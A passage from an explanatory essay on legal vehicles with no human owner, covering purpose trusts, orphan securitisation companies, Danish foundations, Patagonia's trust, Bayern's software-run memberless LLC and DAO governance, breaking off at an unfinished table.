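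The restrictions in section 409 also make a purpose trust a poor way to own a business. Suppose a founder puts a company worth $5 million into a purpose trust to keep it independent, and its value grows to $50 million. A court might decide that the trust no longer needs all of that value for its purpose and send part of it to her heirs, and after 21 years nobody could make the trustee keep the company independent. Oregon State Bar (2025) describes these restrictions as a problem for founders who want their companies to serve workers, customers and the community as well as profit. Oregon passed a separate law for "stewardship trusts" in 2019 to help them.

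### Benefiting without being a beneficiary

People can benefit greatly from a trust that has no beneficiaries. Under Delaware's section 3556, receiving money from a purpose trust does not by itself make someone a beneficiary. For example, a founder could set up a trust to keep his country house in good repair and in use. The trustee would pay for the heating, the gardeners and a new roof while the founder's grandchildren lived there. The grandchildren would have no right to demand a payment, and if the enforcer had the exclusive right to sue, they could not sue the trustee.

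The Cayman statute goes further, because it can deny enforceable rights even to the trust's named beneficiaries. Ogier's *The role of enforcer* (2023) quotes the provision, under which a STAR beneficiary has no standing, as a beneficiary, to enforce the trust and no enforceable right to its property. The enforcer can still act on the beneficiary's behalf. A family might therefore receive all the income from a STAR trust for generations without any member having a claim they could take to court.

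Under Swiss law, it is much harder for a vehicle to have no beneficiaries. Bayern and colleagues explain that a Swiss foundation can exist to preserve a business it runs, but the Federal Supreme Court then assumes that everyone with a stake in the business is a beneficiary. A foundation may have bizarre purposes, but one that ran software purely for the software's own sake might be unlawful for lack of beneficiaries. Bayern and colleagues think a founder could avoid this by having the software do something useful for the public. The foundation would still need a board of at least three humans.

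People can therefore benefit from an entity even when no human holds the residual claim on it. The country-house trust may have no human residual claimant, though it does little except support one family. If control over assets moved into trusts like that one, the broad measure of migration would rise, but the same people would continue to enjoy the money.

### Orphan companies

Banks use purpose trusts and charitable trusts to create companies that belong to nobody in particular. In a securitisation, a bank sells a pool of loans, such as mortgages, to a new company, which raises the money to pay for them by selling bonds to investors. The investors want their money to be safe if the bank fails, and the bank often wants the loans off its balance sheet. Both are easier if the bank does not own the company.

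Someone has to hold the company's shares, so it usually issues a very small number of them to a professional trustee, who holds them on trust for a charity or, in the Cayman Islands, on a STAR trust. Lawyers call the company an orphan because it has no parent company.

The company's contracts commit nearly all of its income to parties other than its shareholder. Suppose it buys £1 billion of mortgages that pay 5% a year, or £50 million. It spends £2 million on running costs and pays £40 million to its bondholders. It has already promised nearly all of the remaining £8 million to the bank, as a fee, as interest on a junior loan or as a delayed part of the price of the mortgages. The company might keep £1,000 a year, which leaves almost nothing for the residual claim that the trustee holds as shareholder.

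The collapse of the British bank Northern Rock drew attention to one such arrangement. The bank had financed more than £40 billion of mortgages through a group of companies called Granite, whose shares a trustee held for charity. The trust named a small charity for people with Down's syndrome in the north-east of England. When reporters contacted the charity in 2007, it had received nothing from Granite and had not known about the trust.

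Anyone asking who receives the residual must therefore check the company's contracts as well as its share register. The money goes to the bondholders and the bank, and through them to pension savers and the bank's shareholders. The directors usually come from a firm that supplies them to many such companies, and they have little to decide because the contracts fix who gets paid and in what order. The company normally closes once it has repaid its bonds. Measuring by net assets keeps orphans from inflating the "no human" column. A company with £1 billion of mortgages and £1 billion of debt adds almost nothing, but it would add £1 billion if only its assets were counted.

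### How Danish foundations control companies

Denmark has the best evidence on large businesses with no human owner at the top. It has more than a thousand industrial foundations, which are foundations that control ordinary companies. The founder gives the foundation shares in the company and cannot take them back. Under the charter, the board's job is usually to look after the company and to give money to causes such as scientific research. Some charters also allow payments to the founder's descendants. Industrial foundations control Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and foundation-controlled companies have at times made up more than half the value of the Danish stock market.

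The Novo Nordisk Foundation wholly owns Novo Holdings, a holding company with about 28% of Novo Nordisk's share capital and about 77% of the votes. Its share of the votes is larger because it holds a class of unlisted shares that each carry ten times the votes of a listed share. The foundation's charter forbids it to give up these shares, so a bidder could buy every listed share held by other investors and still be outvoted.

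Novo Holdings reported total assets of €142 billion at the end of 2024, which made the Novo Nordisk Foundation one of the richest foundations in the world. Most of that was Novo Nordisk stock, which lost about half its value in 2025, so the total will have dropped by tens of billions of euros. The foundation awarded about €1.3 billion in grants in 2024, or about 1% of the total at the end of that year.

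The foundation decides who runs Novo Nordisk, and no human has a residual claim on the foundation. However, other shareholders, including many pension funds, are entitled to about 72% of any dividend, so only the foundation's 28% stake has no human residual claimant.

It used that power in 2025. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, was a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk and thought its board had reacted too slowly to competition in the American market for weight-loss drugs. After the foundation and the board failed to agree on how many directors to replace, the company's chair and its six other independent directors said they would leave. Sørensen took over as chair in November. The other shareholders held most of the capital but too few votes to stop him.

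The people who choose a foundation's board are harder to identify than a company's shareholders. In many Danish foundations the board appoints its own successors, and employees sometimes elect some of the members. Unusually, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the board of Carlsberg's foundation. A public authority supervises industrial foundations and must approve important changes to their charters, so a board cannot simply vote to divide the assets among its members.

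### Whether companies do worse without an owner

There are good reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. The members of a foundation's board don't get richer when the company does, and no bidder can remove them. They have almost as much freedom as the directors of Iwai's self-owning company, although a regulator watches them.

The economist Steen Thomsen has tested this expectation since the 1990s and found little support for it. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), he and Caspar Rose studied companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those with foundation owners performed at least as well as the rest. But a listed company has a share price and outside investors who complain when it falls, so this result is weaker evidence about companies that a foundation owns outright.

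Thomsen and Henry Hansmann then studied why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. They followed 113 of them in Denmark from 2003 to 2008 and measured "managerial distance", which is roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the company's management. Distance is low, for example, when the same people run both. Companies with more distance performed better. They suggest that a separate board judges the company by its results, much as an outside investor would, and so acts like a "virtual owner" even though it cannot keep the profits.

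This is a correlation, and successful companies may simply be able to afford a more elaborate structure. But if the explanation is right, these companies stayed efficient because people outside the management judged its results and could replace it. A vehicle without human owners would lack that check if the same group or program both ran the business and judged its results.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and his colleagues Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn found that Danish foundation-owned companies change their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. Campaigners for foundation ownership often quote a figure from the Danish research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

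That comparison probably exaggerates what the foundation itself contributes. Founders rarely set up a foundation to own a failing business, so the companies that foundations receive have usually proved themselves already. Many ordinary companies also disappear without failing, because a competitor buys them at a good price, whereas a foundation's charter may rule out a sale. Low debt more convincingly explains at least some of the difference, because a company that owes little can survive more bad years.

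The Danish results are good evidence that a large company can prosper for decades without a human at the top who is entitled to its profits. But humans still controlled the companies in these studies. Every company had human directors, and every foundation had a human board under public supervision.

### The Patagonia Purpose Trust

Yvon Chouinard, founder of the American outdoor clothing company Patagonia, gave the company away in September 2022. He and his family transferred all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to the new Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which carry no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes. According to reports at the time, the company was worth about $3 billion and was expected to pay Holdfast around $100 million a year, depending on its profits.

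A Danish founder could have given all the shares to one foundation. American tax law makes this difficult because it penalises private foundations that own more than a certain share of a business, usually 20%. Holdfast is a different kind of nonprofit, which is exempt from this limit and can also lobby and support political campaigns. The family got no income-tax deduction for its gift to Holdfast and paid about $17.5 million in tax on its gift to the trust. Critics pointed out that a sale would have cost the family hundreds of millions of dollars in tax.

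Neither the trust nor Holdfast has an owner, so no human has a residual claim on Patagonia's profits. Patagonia is therefore closer to being ownerless than Novo Nordisk, whose outside shareholders are entitled to most of the dividends.

Control has moved much less. The trust has the votes to choose Patagonia's directors, and its purpose is to protect the company's values and stop later managers from abandoning them. When Patagonia announced the arrangement, it said the Chouinard family would elect and oversee the trust's leaders and remain on the company's board.

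## Companies with no members, governed by software

Patagonia's trust and the Danish foundations have no owners, but people still run them. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law also allows a company with no owner and no human manager.

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the fact that software could now hold money. A bank opens accounts only for people and legal entities, but anything with the right cryptographic key can spend a bitcoin. A file-backup program could therefore charge customers in bitcoin and use it to rent more disk space. Bayern also imagined software that runs a network of vending machines and pays people to install and restock them. He expected some programmers to build such businesses for the technical challenge, and some customers to help pay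 for them in the hope of lower prices.

The vending software could pay its suppliers, but it could not own the machines, sign a lease or sue a supplier who cheated it, because the law does not recognise a program as a person. In Bayern's solution, the founder puts the program in charge of an LLC, which is already a legal person and can do all of these things, so the legal status of software does not have to change. An ordinary US corporation would be less suitable because, according to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, its managers must be human beings, while other kinds of firm can be managed by a company.

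### How an agreement adopts a program's decisions

Contracts already make what people owe depend on outside events. If a mortgage rate follows a published index, the borrower owes more when the index rises, even though the index is not a party to the mortgage. An LLC's operating agreement can likewise make the company's decisions depend on a program's output. It might provide that the company will buy whatever the program orders, up to $10,000 a day, if the order carries a particular digital signature. The order then counts as the company's act because the agreement adopted it in advance.

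Bayern requires only that the program have "verifiable states or output", meaning that a court could establish what the program had decided. The program does not have to be intelligent. His examples include a simple escrow service and a cloud computing broker, and he says that people following a fixed procedure could replace the software. In effect, "a contract" can act as a legal entity (Bayern, 2021).

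The legal personhood Bayern claims for software is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. He leaves constitutional rights aside. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* also includes freedom of speech among the benefits an AI system would get. American companies have some speech rights, but Bayern's argument does not depend on whether a company with no people in it would have them.

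### The four steps

Bayern set out the procedure in a longer article in 2015 and repeated it in 2019:

1. The founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the hardware the software runs on and any intellectual property it needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

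Nobody now disputes that one person can form an LLC, although Bayern points out that lawyers saw one-person companies as a loophole a few generations ago. An LLC can also clearly own computers and copyrights.

The operating agreement is slightly more open to challenge. Work by another legal scholar, Lauren Scholz, suggests that a contract may be too indefinite to enforce if it defers to software in an open-ended way. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary. His answer is convincing for a program that brokers storage. An AI agent free to enter any line of business would be harder to describe in advance, but the agreement could still identify the system and the signature it uses, and human managers often have equally wide discretion.

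The serious dispute is about whether the founder can leave for good.

### What happens when the last member leaves

The Uniform Law Commission drafts model statutes that US states can adopt. Under its *Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006), an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. More than twenty states have based their LLC laws on the act, according to Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019).

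The drafters had ordinary reasons to allow a temporary gap in membership. Bayern gives the example of an LLC that holds a family's assets. When one parent dies, the other becomes the sole member. When that parent dies too, the children have thirty days to decide whether to join, and the company may have no members in the meantime. Dissolving it immediately would be harsh.

Bayern's argument depends on whether the founder can change the 90-day rule. Most rules in an LLC statute are defaults that the operating agreement can replace. The 2006 act listed the rules that an agreement could not replace. The list included a court's power, at a member's request, to dissolve the company for fraud or oppression, but it did not include the 90-day rule. Bayern concluded that an operating agreement could extend the period indefinitely, though he acknowledged in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight.

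That explanation became less likely when the commission revised the act in 2013. The official comment to the dissolution section of the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (2006)* (2014), which Bayern quotes, classifies all the grounds for dissolution as defaults except dissolution by a court or by the state. The drafters did consider which of these rules a founder could change, and they included the 90-day rule, though they may never have thought about a company run by software.

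Under New York's statute, an LLC dissolves when it has no members, unless the last member's legal representative agrees to continue it and a new member joins within 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Bayern reads "or such other period" as letting the agreement set a period of any length.

This reading is weaker in New York than under the uniform act. The New York period gives someone time to bring in a new member, and an agreement that sets it at 10,000 years means that nobody ever has to. The statute's wording sets no maximum, but a judge could reasonably hold that the period must be one in which somebody might look for a member.

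### The profits after the founder has gone

Someone may still hold an ownership interest in a company that has no members. Under the uniform act, a member who withdraws loses the right to take part in running the company but by default keeps the right to its payouts. A founder who follows only the four steps would therefore keep receiving any money the company distributed, and his heirs would inherit that right.

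Suppose the company earns $1 million a year and its software pays out half. The founder gets $500,000 even though he is no longer a member, and the half the company keeps increases what he or his heirs would receive if it closed. To remove himself completely, he must also cancel his right to payouts or give it to an ownerless entity, such as a charity. A program would then govern the company and no human would have a residual claim on it.

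Some founders might want to keep human beneficiaries. Bayern describes a company whose software gives grants to people who produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Like a university's students, the mathematicians would benefit but would have no residual claim, unless the agreement entitled them to whatever was left over.

### Scherer's objection

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. His argument in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relies on what an LLC is, how the statutes expect people to run one, and what legislatures meant to allow. Bayern quotes and answers him at length.

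New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Scherer infers that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC go 180 days without members. If the definition does not prevent a 180-day gap, it can hardly determine how long a gap may be. This defeats the argument from the definition, but it does not show that an LLC can go without members indefinitely.

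Scherer also relies on the structure of the statutes, under which either members or managers run an LLC. Bayern finds that this proves very little under the uniform act, which defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers counts as member-managed. Bayern reads the definitions correctly, but the drafters probably did not have anything like this in mind.

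Scherer points out that New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her". He calls this a "legislative Freudian slip" that reveals the legislature expected human beings to have ultimate control. Bayern answers that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades and that statutes often use such pronouns loosely.

Bayern also points out that memberless companies already exist for limited purposes. Lawyers sometimes register "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until a client needs a company. Virginia's statute expressly allows an LLC to start without members and, by Bayern's account, sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. He accepts that a shelf company is different from one that trades on its own. The shelf company has no members because nobody has started using it yet, so it is weak evidence that legislatures would accept a business that permanently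 has no members.

These points reflect Scherer's broader claim that a company without humans would be an absurd result. American courts can depart from the literal words of a statute to avoid an absurdity. Bayern replies that each element is already familiar, since lawmakers have provided for memberless companies, and software accepts online orders and applies scheduled pay rises without anyone approving each one. He thinks a court would need to identify some actual harm, such as fraud, and should then address that harm.

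Bayern's reading of the text is the stronger one, at least under the uniform act, but a judge's ruling is harder to predict. The statutes let founders change a rule about temporary gaps in membership, and a judge who disliked the result could hold that a permanent gap is different.

### Who would challenge such a company

Bayern thinks a challenge would come too late to be practical. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. If they persuaded a court that the company had dissolved, it is unclear whether the seller would get the house back and keep the money, or whether the state would seize the house. Bayern also doubts that the neighbours have suffered a wrong they could sue over.

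A court could avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the sale alone. As Bayern himself explains elsewhere in his reply to Scherer, a dissolved company continues to exist while it sells its property and pays its debts, which can take years. The seller would keep the $350,000, and someone would sell the house for the company. The court would then have to decide only who gets whatever is left of the $390,000.

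The founder's heirs are much more likely than the neighbours to bring such a case, so the first real test of Bayern's theory could well be an inheritance dispute. The heirs have $390,000 to gain, and if the founder gave up his right to payouts, they could argue that the waiver was invalid. They would also have a natural role in winding up the company, because the uniform act lets the last member's legal representative do this when a dissolved company has no members.

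### Two companies that are each other's members

Bayern's second design is for a founder who worries that an LLC must always have a member. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to software. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company is now the other's only member, so the 90-day period never begins. The New York definition is no longer an obstacle either, since an LLC counts as a person.

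This design removes the human, provided the founder also gives up his rights to payouts. A and B then distribute money only to each other, as the firms in the ring of twelve do once the ring has bought its last outside share.

The companies' power over each other depends on how the founder writes their operating agreements. An LLC's sole member can normally rewrite its agreement, so each company's software could change the rules that the other's software works under. To prevent this, the founder would have to lock both agreements against changes. The arrangement can work without either company voting, because each can continue to follow its own agreement.

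Each company also depends on the other's survival. If A misses its annual filings and the state eventually ends its existence, B loses its only member and the 90-day period begins. Adding a third company to the ring would reduce this risk.

### Agreements that members cannot change

Bayern's other fallback keeps human members but makes them nearly powerless. He borrows the term "vetogate" from political science, where it means a point at which opponents can block a bill. A founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small fee each to become members, and require 990 of them to agree before anyone can change the operating agreement or overrule the software. To be safe, the founder could pay 20 of them a little more to vote no every time, so that at most 980 would vote yes.

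Four like-minded people could do something similar by requiring unanimous consent and promising one another not to interfere. This is safer than leaving one founder as the sole member, who could by default rewrite the agreement and take the money.

However, these people are all still around, and the temptation to break a lock of this kind grows with the company's wealth. If the four friends' company becomes worth $40 million, they can all agree to close it and take $10 million each. The friends are the people most likely to enforce their promises to one another, but all four would be breaking them. The 1,000 strangers would get only $40,000 each, but an organiser who promised them that much might win over 990, including 10 of the 20 who had taken a small fee to vote no.

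Bayern notes that the uniform act also allows a stricter rule, under which any amendment requires an outsider's approval or must meet some condition. This rule could bind even a sole member. It would further limit his control, but he would still be entitled to the profits unless he gave them up separately.

A member can also ask a court to dissolve an LLC that can no longer operate according to its agreement, and the agreement cannot take away that right. Bayern expects this to matter little, because judges rarely grant such requests and decide them based on the agreement's purpose. If the founders intended software to run the company and it does, the company is still operating according to its agreement, even though the members cannot interfere.

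Bayern mentions concealment as an option for founders whom no court would help. Operating agreements are private, so a founder could hide the arrangement or falsely name someone as a member. Such companies would still be unlawful, and they would be very hard to count because a public register would show each one as an LLC with a name and a mailing address, much like any other.

### Why one state may be enough

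US courts generally decide questions about a company's internal governance under the law of the state where it was formed. A founder in Ohio can form an LLC in another state and do business in Ohio under the other state's governance rules. Bayern therefore needs only one state to accept his reading. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) connects this point with charter competition.

Other countries may be less accommodating. A 2016 post published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law considers a US LLC operating in Germany and concludes that it is unclear how far countries will tolerate new uses of foreign company forms. A country that recognises American LLCs may be assuming they have members.

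### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

The Swiss lawyer Daniel Häusermann responded to Bayern's argument in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*. The two then joined four other lawyers to compare American, German, Swiss and British law. They found that neither a Swiss foundation nor a Swiss corporation allows what Bayern proposes, because a foundation needs three human board members and a corporation needs shareholders who can vote.

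The same paper considers two British forms, the ordinary company and the limited liability partnership (LLP). A British company must have at least one human director, but an LLP has no directors. Its members run it under a private agreement, much as the members of an American LLC do. Those members can all be companies, so the law does not require a human among them.

A British LLP needs two members to form, and a court can wind it up if the number falls below two. Bayern's four steps would therefore leave it open to being wound up as soon as its founders left. A ring of LLPs that are members of one another would need at least three, so that each has the other two as members. This would formally satisfy the two-member rule without any human member, although a British court might still refuse to accept it.

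| Legal form | Can it exist without members? | Must a human manage it? |
|---|---|---|
| US LLC | For 90 days by default under the uniform act; beyond that, disputed | No |
| German GmbH | For a transitional period, on the prevailing view | Yes, at least one director |
| Swiss foundation | Yes, it never has any | Yes, a board of at least three |
| Swiss corporation | No | Yes, at least one director |
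| British company | No | Yes, at least one director |
| British LLP | No, and a court can wind it up with fewer than two | No, its members can be companies |

The American LLC is unusual because its statutes require no human manager and perhaps no permanent member. Each of the European forms requires at least one of the two. German, Swiss and British companies must have a human director. In practice, the director could approve whatever the software proposed, but would still have legal duties and could refuse.

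### The law outside the company

Bayern claims only that nobody inside the company would have to govern it. The company must still pay taxes, obey regulations and perform its contracts like any other LLC, and creditors can still seize its property.

Lawsuits are a particular danger for a company with no people. An LLC must keep an address where others can deliver legal papers. Suppose a customer sues for $200,000 and the software does not recognise the papers as a lawsuit. When the deadline for a reply passes, the court can enter a default judgment, meaning the customer wins because nobody defended the case. Bayern suggests hiring a lawyer at the outset with authority only to respond to lawsuits. Today's AI agents could probably read the papers and find a lawyer themselves, which was much less realistic when he first wrote about the problem in 2014. But the operating agreement would have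 to make clear whose instructions that lawyer should follow.

The state can also dissolve an LLC that fails to pay its fees or file its reports, and the operating agreement cannot prevent this. After a dissolved company pays its debts, any remaining money goes to whoever has a right to its payouts. If the founder has eliminated all such rights, the state might take the money as unclaimed property.

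Limited liability does not excuse people from harm they cause through their own negligence, so an LLC does not protect a careless programmer. Bayern gives the example of delivery drones that injure someone. Their designer could remain liable for releasing a dangerous system long after giving up all control over it. Bayern also suggests that a state could legally recognize software-run companies in exchange for an annual fee, a digital address for court papers and the prompt payment of judgments.

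### Courts and legislatures since 2019

No court appears to have ruled on an LLC that its founder meant to leave permanently without members. Bayern cited no such decision in 2019, and PBS describes the effect the two-company version would have if courts upheld it. The argument therefore still rests on Bayern's expert reading of the statutes, and it has drawn one detailed published objection.

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, and Utah did the same in 2024. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines these laws. Other states have considered similar proposals, and *The Personhood Predicament*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, discusses this trend.

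These laws may not stop Bayern's company, because the legal person in his design is the LLC and the software never owns anything. They would still help someone making Scherer's argument in Idaho or Utah. A judge there could treat the ban as evidence that the legislature did not want software to get the same powers indirectly. But if the company was formed in another state, the judge would normally apply that state's law to its internal governance.

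Reyes reports that several other states have changed their business law to accommodate businesses operated entirely through code. Vermont's 2018 law lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. Members can therefore hand decisions over to software, but the law does not settle whether they can all then leave the company.

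## DAOs and the treasuries they hold

Vermont's law also lets a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, register as a company. A DAO keeps its money and its voting rules on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers each hold a copy of and update together. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically when their conditions are met. Unlike Bayern's company, which must register with a state before it can own anything, a DAO can start without registering anywhere, because its treasury is held at a blockchain address that only its smart contract can spend from.

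### From a proposal to a payment

A DAO's members are whoever holds its tokens, which trade on exchanges much as shares do. Each token usually carries one vote. Uniswap, a crypto exchange that runs on smart contracts, has a large DAO whose token is called UNI. In August 2025 the nonprofit that supports the exchange asked UNI holders to register the DAO in Wyoming and to pay for this from the treasury. The proposal, the Uniswap Foundation's *Establish Uniswap Governance as "DUNI," a Wyoming DUNA* (2025), went through these steps:

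1. **A trial vote.** Holders voted on a website, which is cheaper than voting on the blockchain but moves no money. Goverland's page on the proposal (2025) shows 41.26 million UNI in favour and about 31 UNI against.
2. **A proposal in code.** The foundation then posted the exact instructions for the smart contract to carry out. According to the proposal's forum post (2025), one payment was 1,583,493 UNI, worth $16.5 million, for legal defence and taxes. Another was 7,198 UNI, worth $75,000, for the firm that would handle the paperwork.
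3. **The binding vote.** Voting on the blockchain opened two days later. A token counts only if its holder has registered it to vote or delegated its vote to someone else.
4. **The quorum.** At least 40 million UNI must back a proposal, or it fails.
5. **The delay and the payment.** A successful proposal waits about two days, which gives holders time to react. The contract then sends the tokens, and no treasurer has to sign anything.

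The DAO made a much larger decision in December 2025, when it voted to destroy 100 million UNI from its treasury and to start collecting a fee on trades. ForkLog reports 125,342,017 UNI in favour and 742 against. The votes in favour came to about a fifth of the UNI held outside the treasury.

### Who can change the code

Nobody can rewrite Uniswap's core trading programs. Token holders could turn on the fee only because the developers had built in a switch for it. In most DAOs, however, token holders can vote to change the governance rules.

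*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Thirty of them have no overall limit on how many tokens they can create, and 19 of those have no annual limit either. In these DAOs, a majority could shrink everyone else's stake by issuing new tokens.

Sometimes a few people hold the real power in a DAO because they hold the keys to its wallet. In two of the 48 DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, token holders elect a council of seven every six months. The council controls a shared wallet, and after an election the outgoing members have to hand it over themselves. If they refused, the voters could not make the software remove them.

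A majority can also vote to take the treasury. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large holder known as Humpy bought enough tokens in 2024 to pass a proposal to move part of the reserves of Compound, a lending service, into a vault he controlled. He dropped the plan after negotiations. In 2022 an attacker used borrowed money to take control of another DAO, Beanstalk, which lost $182 million. A company's majority shareholder who tried this would face a lawsuit for breach of duty, but a smart contract carries out any proposal that gets enough votes.

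### The DAO of 2016

In 2016, an investment fund called The DAO became a test of whether code or people had final authority. It ran on the Ethereum blockchain, whose currency is ether, and raised over $150 million within weeks. *Can a Bot Run a Company?* (O'Sullivan, 2016) described the plan shortly before it went wrong. Contractors would propose projects, "curators" would screen them, and token holders would vote on which to fund, with a quorum of 20%. The DAO's terms stated that its code overrode any other description of the deal.

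Its designers worried that a majority might rob the minority, so they let any holder leave with their share of the ether and put it in a new "child DAO". Because of a bug, the contract paid out before it reduced the holder's balance, so a program could withdraw the same money repeatedly. *Law and the Blockchain* (Rodrigues, 2018) compares this to a cash machine that does not update the customer's account. On 17 June someone used the bug to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million, into a child DAO.

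In an open letter, someone claiming to be the person responsible quoted The DAO's own terms and said the ether was a reward that the code allowed. The claim was reasonable under those terms, and nobody inside The DAO could reverse the transfer. But the code depended on a ledger maintained on many people's computers, and those people could agree to change it. In a poll of ether holders, between 85% and 89% of the votes backed a change, although the voters held only a small part of all ether. In July most of the network adopted a new version of the ledger that returned the investors' money. A minority kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the transfer still stands.

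People were therefore able to override the code, but only because most of the network agreed to act, and The DAO held around 14% of all ether. Smaller losses have not produced the same agreement. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that hundreds of wallets relied on, which froze about 514,000 ether, and the network never restored access. The network did not reverse the losses of Beanstalk's users either. For an ordinary DAO, what the code does is usually final unless a court can reach whoever ends up with the money.

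### How much money DAOs hold

DAOs hold little money by the standards of large foundations. U.Today's *Beyond DeFi* estimated in early 2026 that more than 13,000 DAOs together held $20–25 billion, down from a peak above $40 billion. It does not explain its estimate, but *The rise and fall of DAOstack* gives a similar total of $24 billion for February 2024, taken from the tracking site DeepDAO. Even $25 billion is less than a fifth of what the Novo Nordisk Foundation's holding company reported holding at the end of 2024.

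These totals can also overstate what DAOs own, because many treasuries consist largely of the DAO's own tokens. Suppose a DAO has issued 1,000 tokens and kept 400 of them, and its only other asset is $6 million in cash. Dividing the cash among the 600 tokens that other people hold makes each worth $10,000. A tracking site that values the DAO's 400 tokens at the same price will report a treasury of $10 million, although the DAO has only $6 million besides its own tokens. The DAO could sell those tokens to raise money, but the buyers would then share in the treasury too.

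In September 2025 Uniswap's treasury held 37% of all UNI. The Uniswap Foundation's voting site listed its value as about $812 million in 2026. Destroying 100 million UNI had reduced the stated value by hundreds of millions of dollars but took nothing from the other holders.

### How few holders decide

Pahari and colleagues used ledger data from 1 September 2025 and found that the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs they studied. This measure is imperfect because the ledger shows wallets, not people. One person can own several wallets, and an exchange's wallet can hold tokens for thousands of customers.

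Most tokens are never used to vote. In the 36 DAOs that require holders to register their tokens before voting, an average of only 21% of the tokens outside the treasury and employee lock-ups had been registered. Many people leave their tokens on an exchange or lend them out, which usually means giving up the vote. When the exchange Binance registered to vote in Uniswap's DAO in 2022, other holders objected so strongly that it withdrew and called the registration a mistake.

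Balietti and colleagues cite a larger study of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues, which found average turnout of about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. Voters who each cast more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. In 2025, DL News covered a report on six large DAOs, which found that median voter participation fell in five of them, but the number of votes cast rose in all six. According to the report, this is because small holders increasingly lend their votes to professional delegates.

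*Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found much higher participation among DAOs on a different blockchain, the Internet Computer, with about 64% of voting power used. This figure doesn't measure how many people voted. The Internet Computer pays holders for voting and lets them automatically copy someone else's vote, so a few people could still be making most of the decisions.

Small token holders have as little reason to study proposals as the small shareholders Berle and Means described. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026) suggests that the problem gets worse as a DAO gets busier, because the most active participants end up in control if proposals multiply faster than ordinary holders can read them.

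### How US courts treat unregistered DAOs

Under American law, two or more people who run a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to be. Each partner can be liable for all the partnership's debts. Rodrigues argued in 2018 that The DAO had been a partnership, though she thought anonymity would protect its token holders in practice.

Two judges in California have since let lawsuits proceed on the argument that a DAO's members are partners. After a hacker stole about $55 million from a trading service called bZx in 2021, users sued people connected with its DAO. In 2023 a federal judge let the case continue because the users had plausibly alleged that holders of the DAO's governance tokens were partners. In 2024 another judge reached a similar conclusion about Lido, a service that pools ether. He let claims proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly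 helped run it, but dismissed a fourth because the complaint contained too little detail about its role.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued bZx's successor, Ooki DAO, for illegal trading. Because the DAO had no office, the regulator delivered the court papers through the website's help chat and an online forum. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in 2023 the court fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

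These rulings show a serious risk to token holders, but they don't settle how far it extends. The bZx and Lido decisions only allowed lawsuits to continue, and the Ooki judgment was unopposed. No US court appears to have made an ordinary small holder pay a DAO's debts after a contested trial. In the Ooki case, the regulator argued that holders became members by voting, which gives small holders another reason not to vote.

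### Wyoming's two legal forms

A 2021 Wyoming law lets a DAO register as an LLC, which protects its members from the DAO's debts. Kashin's *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. As passed, it also let founders declare their company "algorithmically managed", meaning that it would be run by smart contracts instead of its members.

This looks like the company Bayern described, except that an algorithmically managed company still had members. The law required its smart contracts to be changeable, so somebody had to have the power to change them. It also dissolved any DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year. A 2022 amendment appears to have narrowed the option by giving management to the members, alone or together with smart contracts.

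In 2024 Wyoming created a second form, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups of at least 100 members. An association can run a business, but it must spend the income on a nonprofit purpose and cannot pay dividends. It can pay members reasonable amounts for their work. Uniswap's DAO adopted this form in 2025. L2BEAT, a research group that votes on behalf of other UNI holders, supported the change because it would protect individuals from liability and let the DAO sign contracts as a legal entity.

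### When a DAO has no human beneficiary

Token holders usually have the residual claim, even if the DAO has never paid them anything. UNI holders got no income from trading fees for five years, but they could always vote to change that, and eventually did. ConstitutionDAO, which raised over $40 million to bid for a copy of the US Constitution, refunded its contributors when it lost the auction. In four other situations, there may be no residual claimant.

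| Situation | Who receives the residual | Who decides | Who can amend or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
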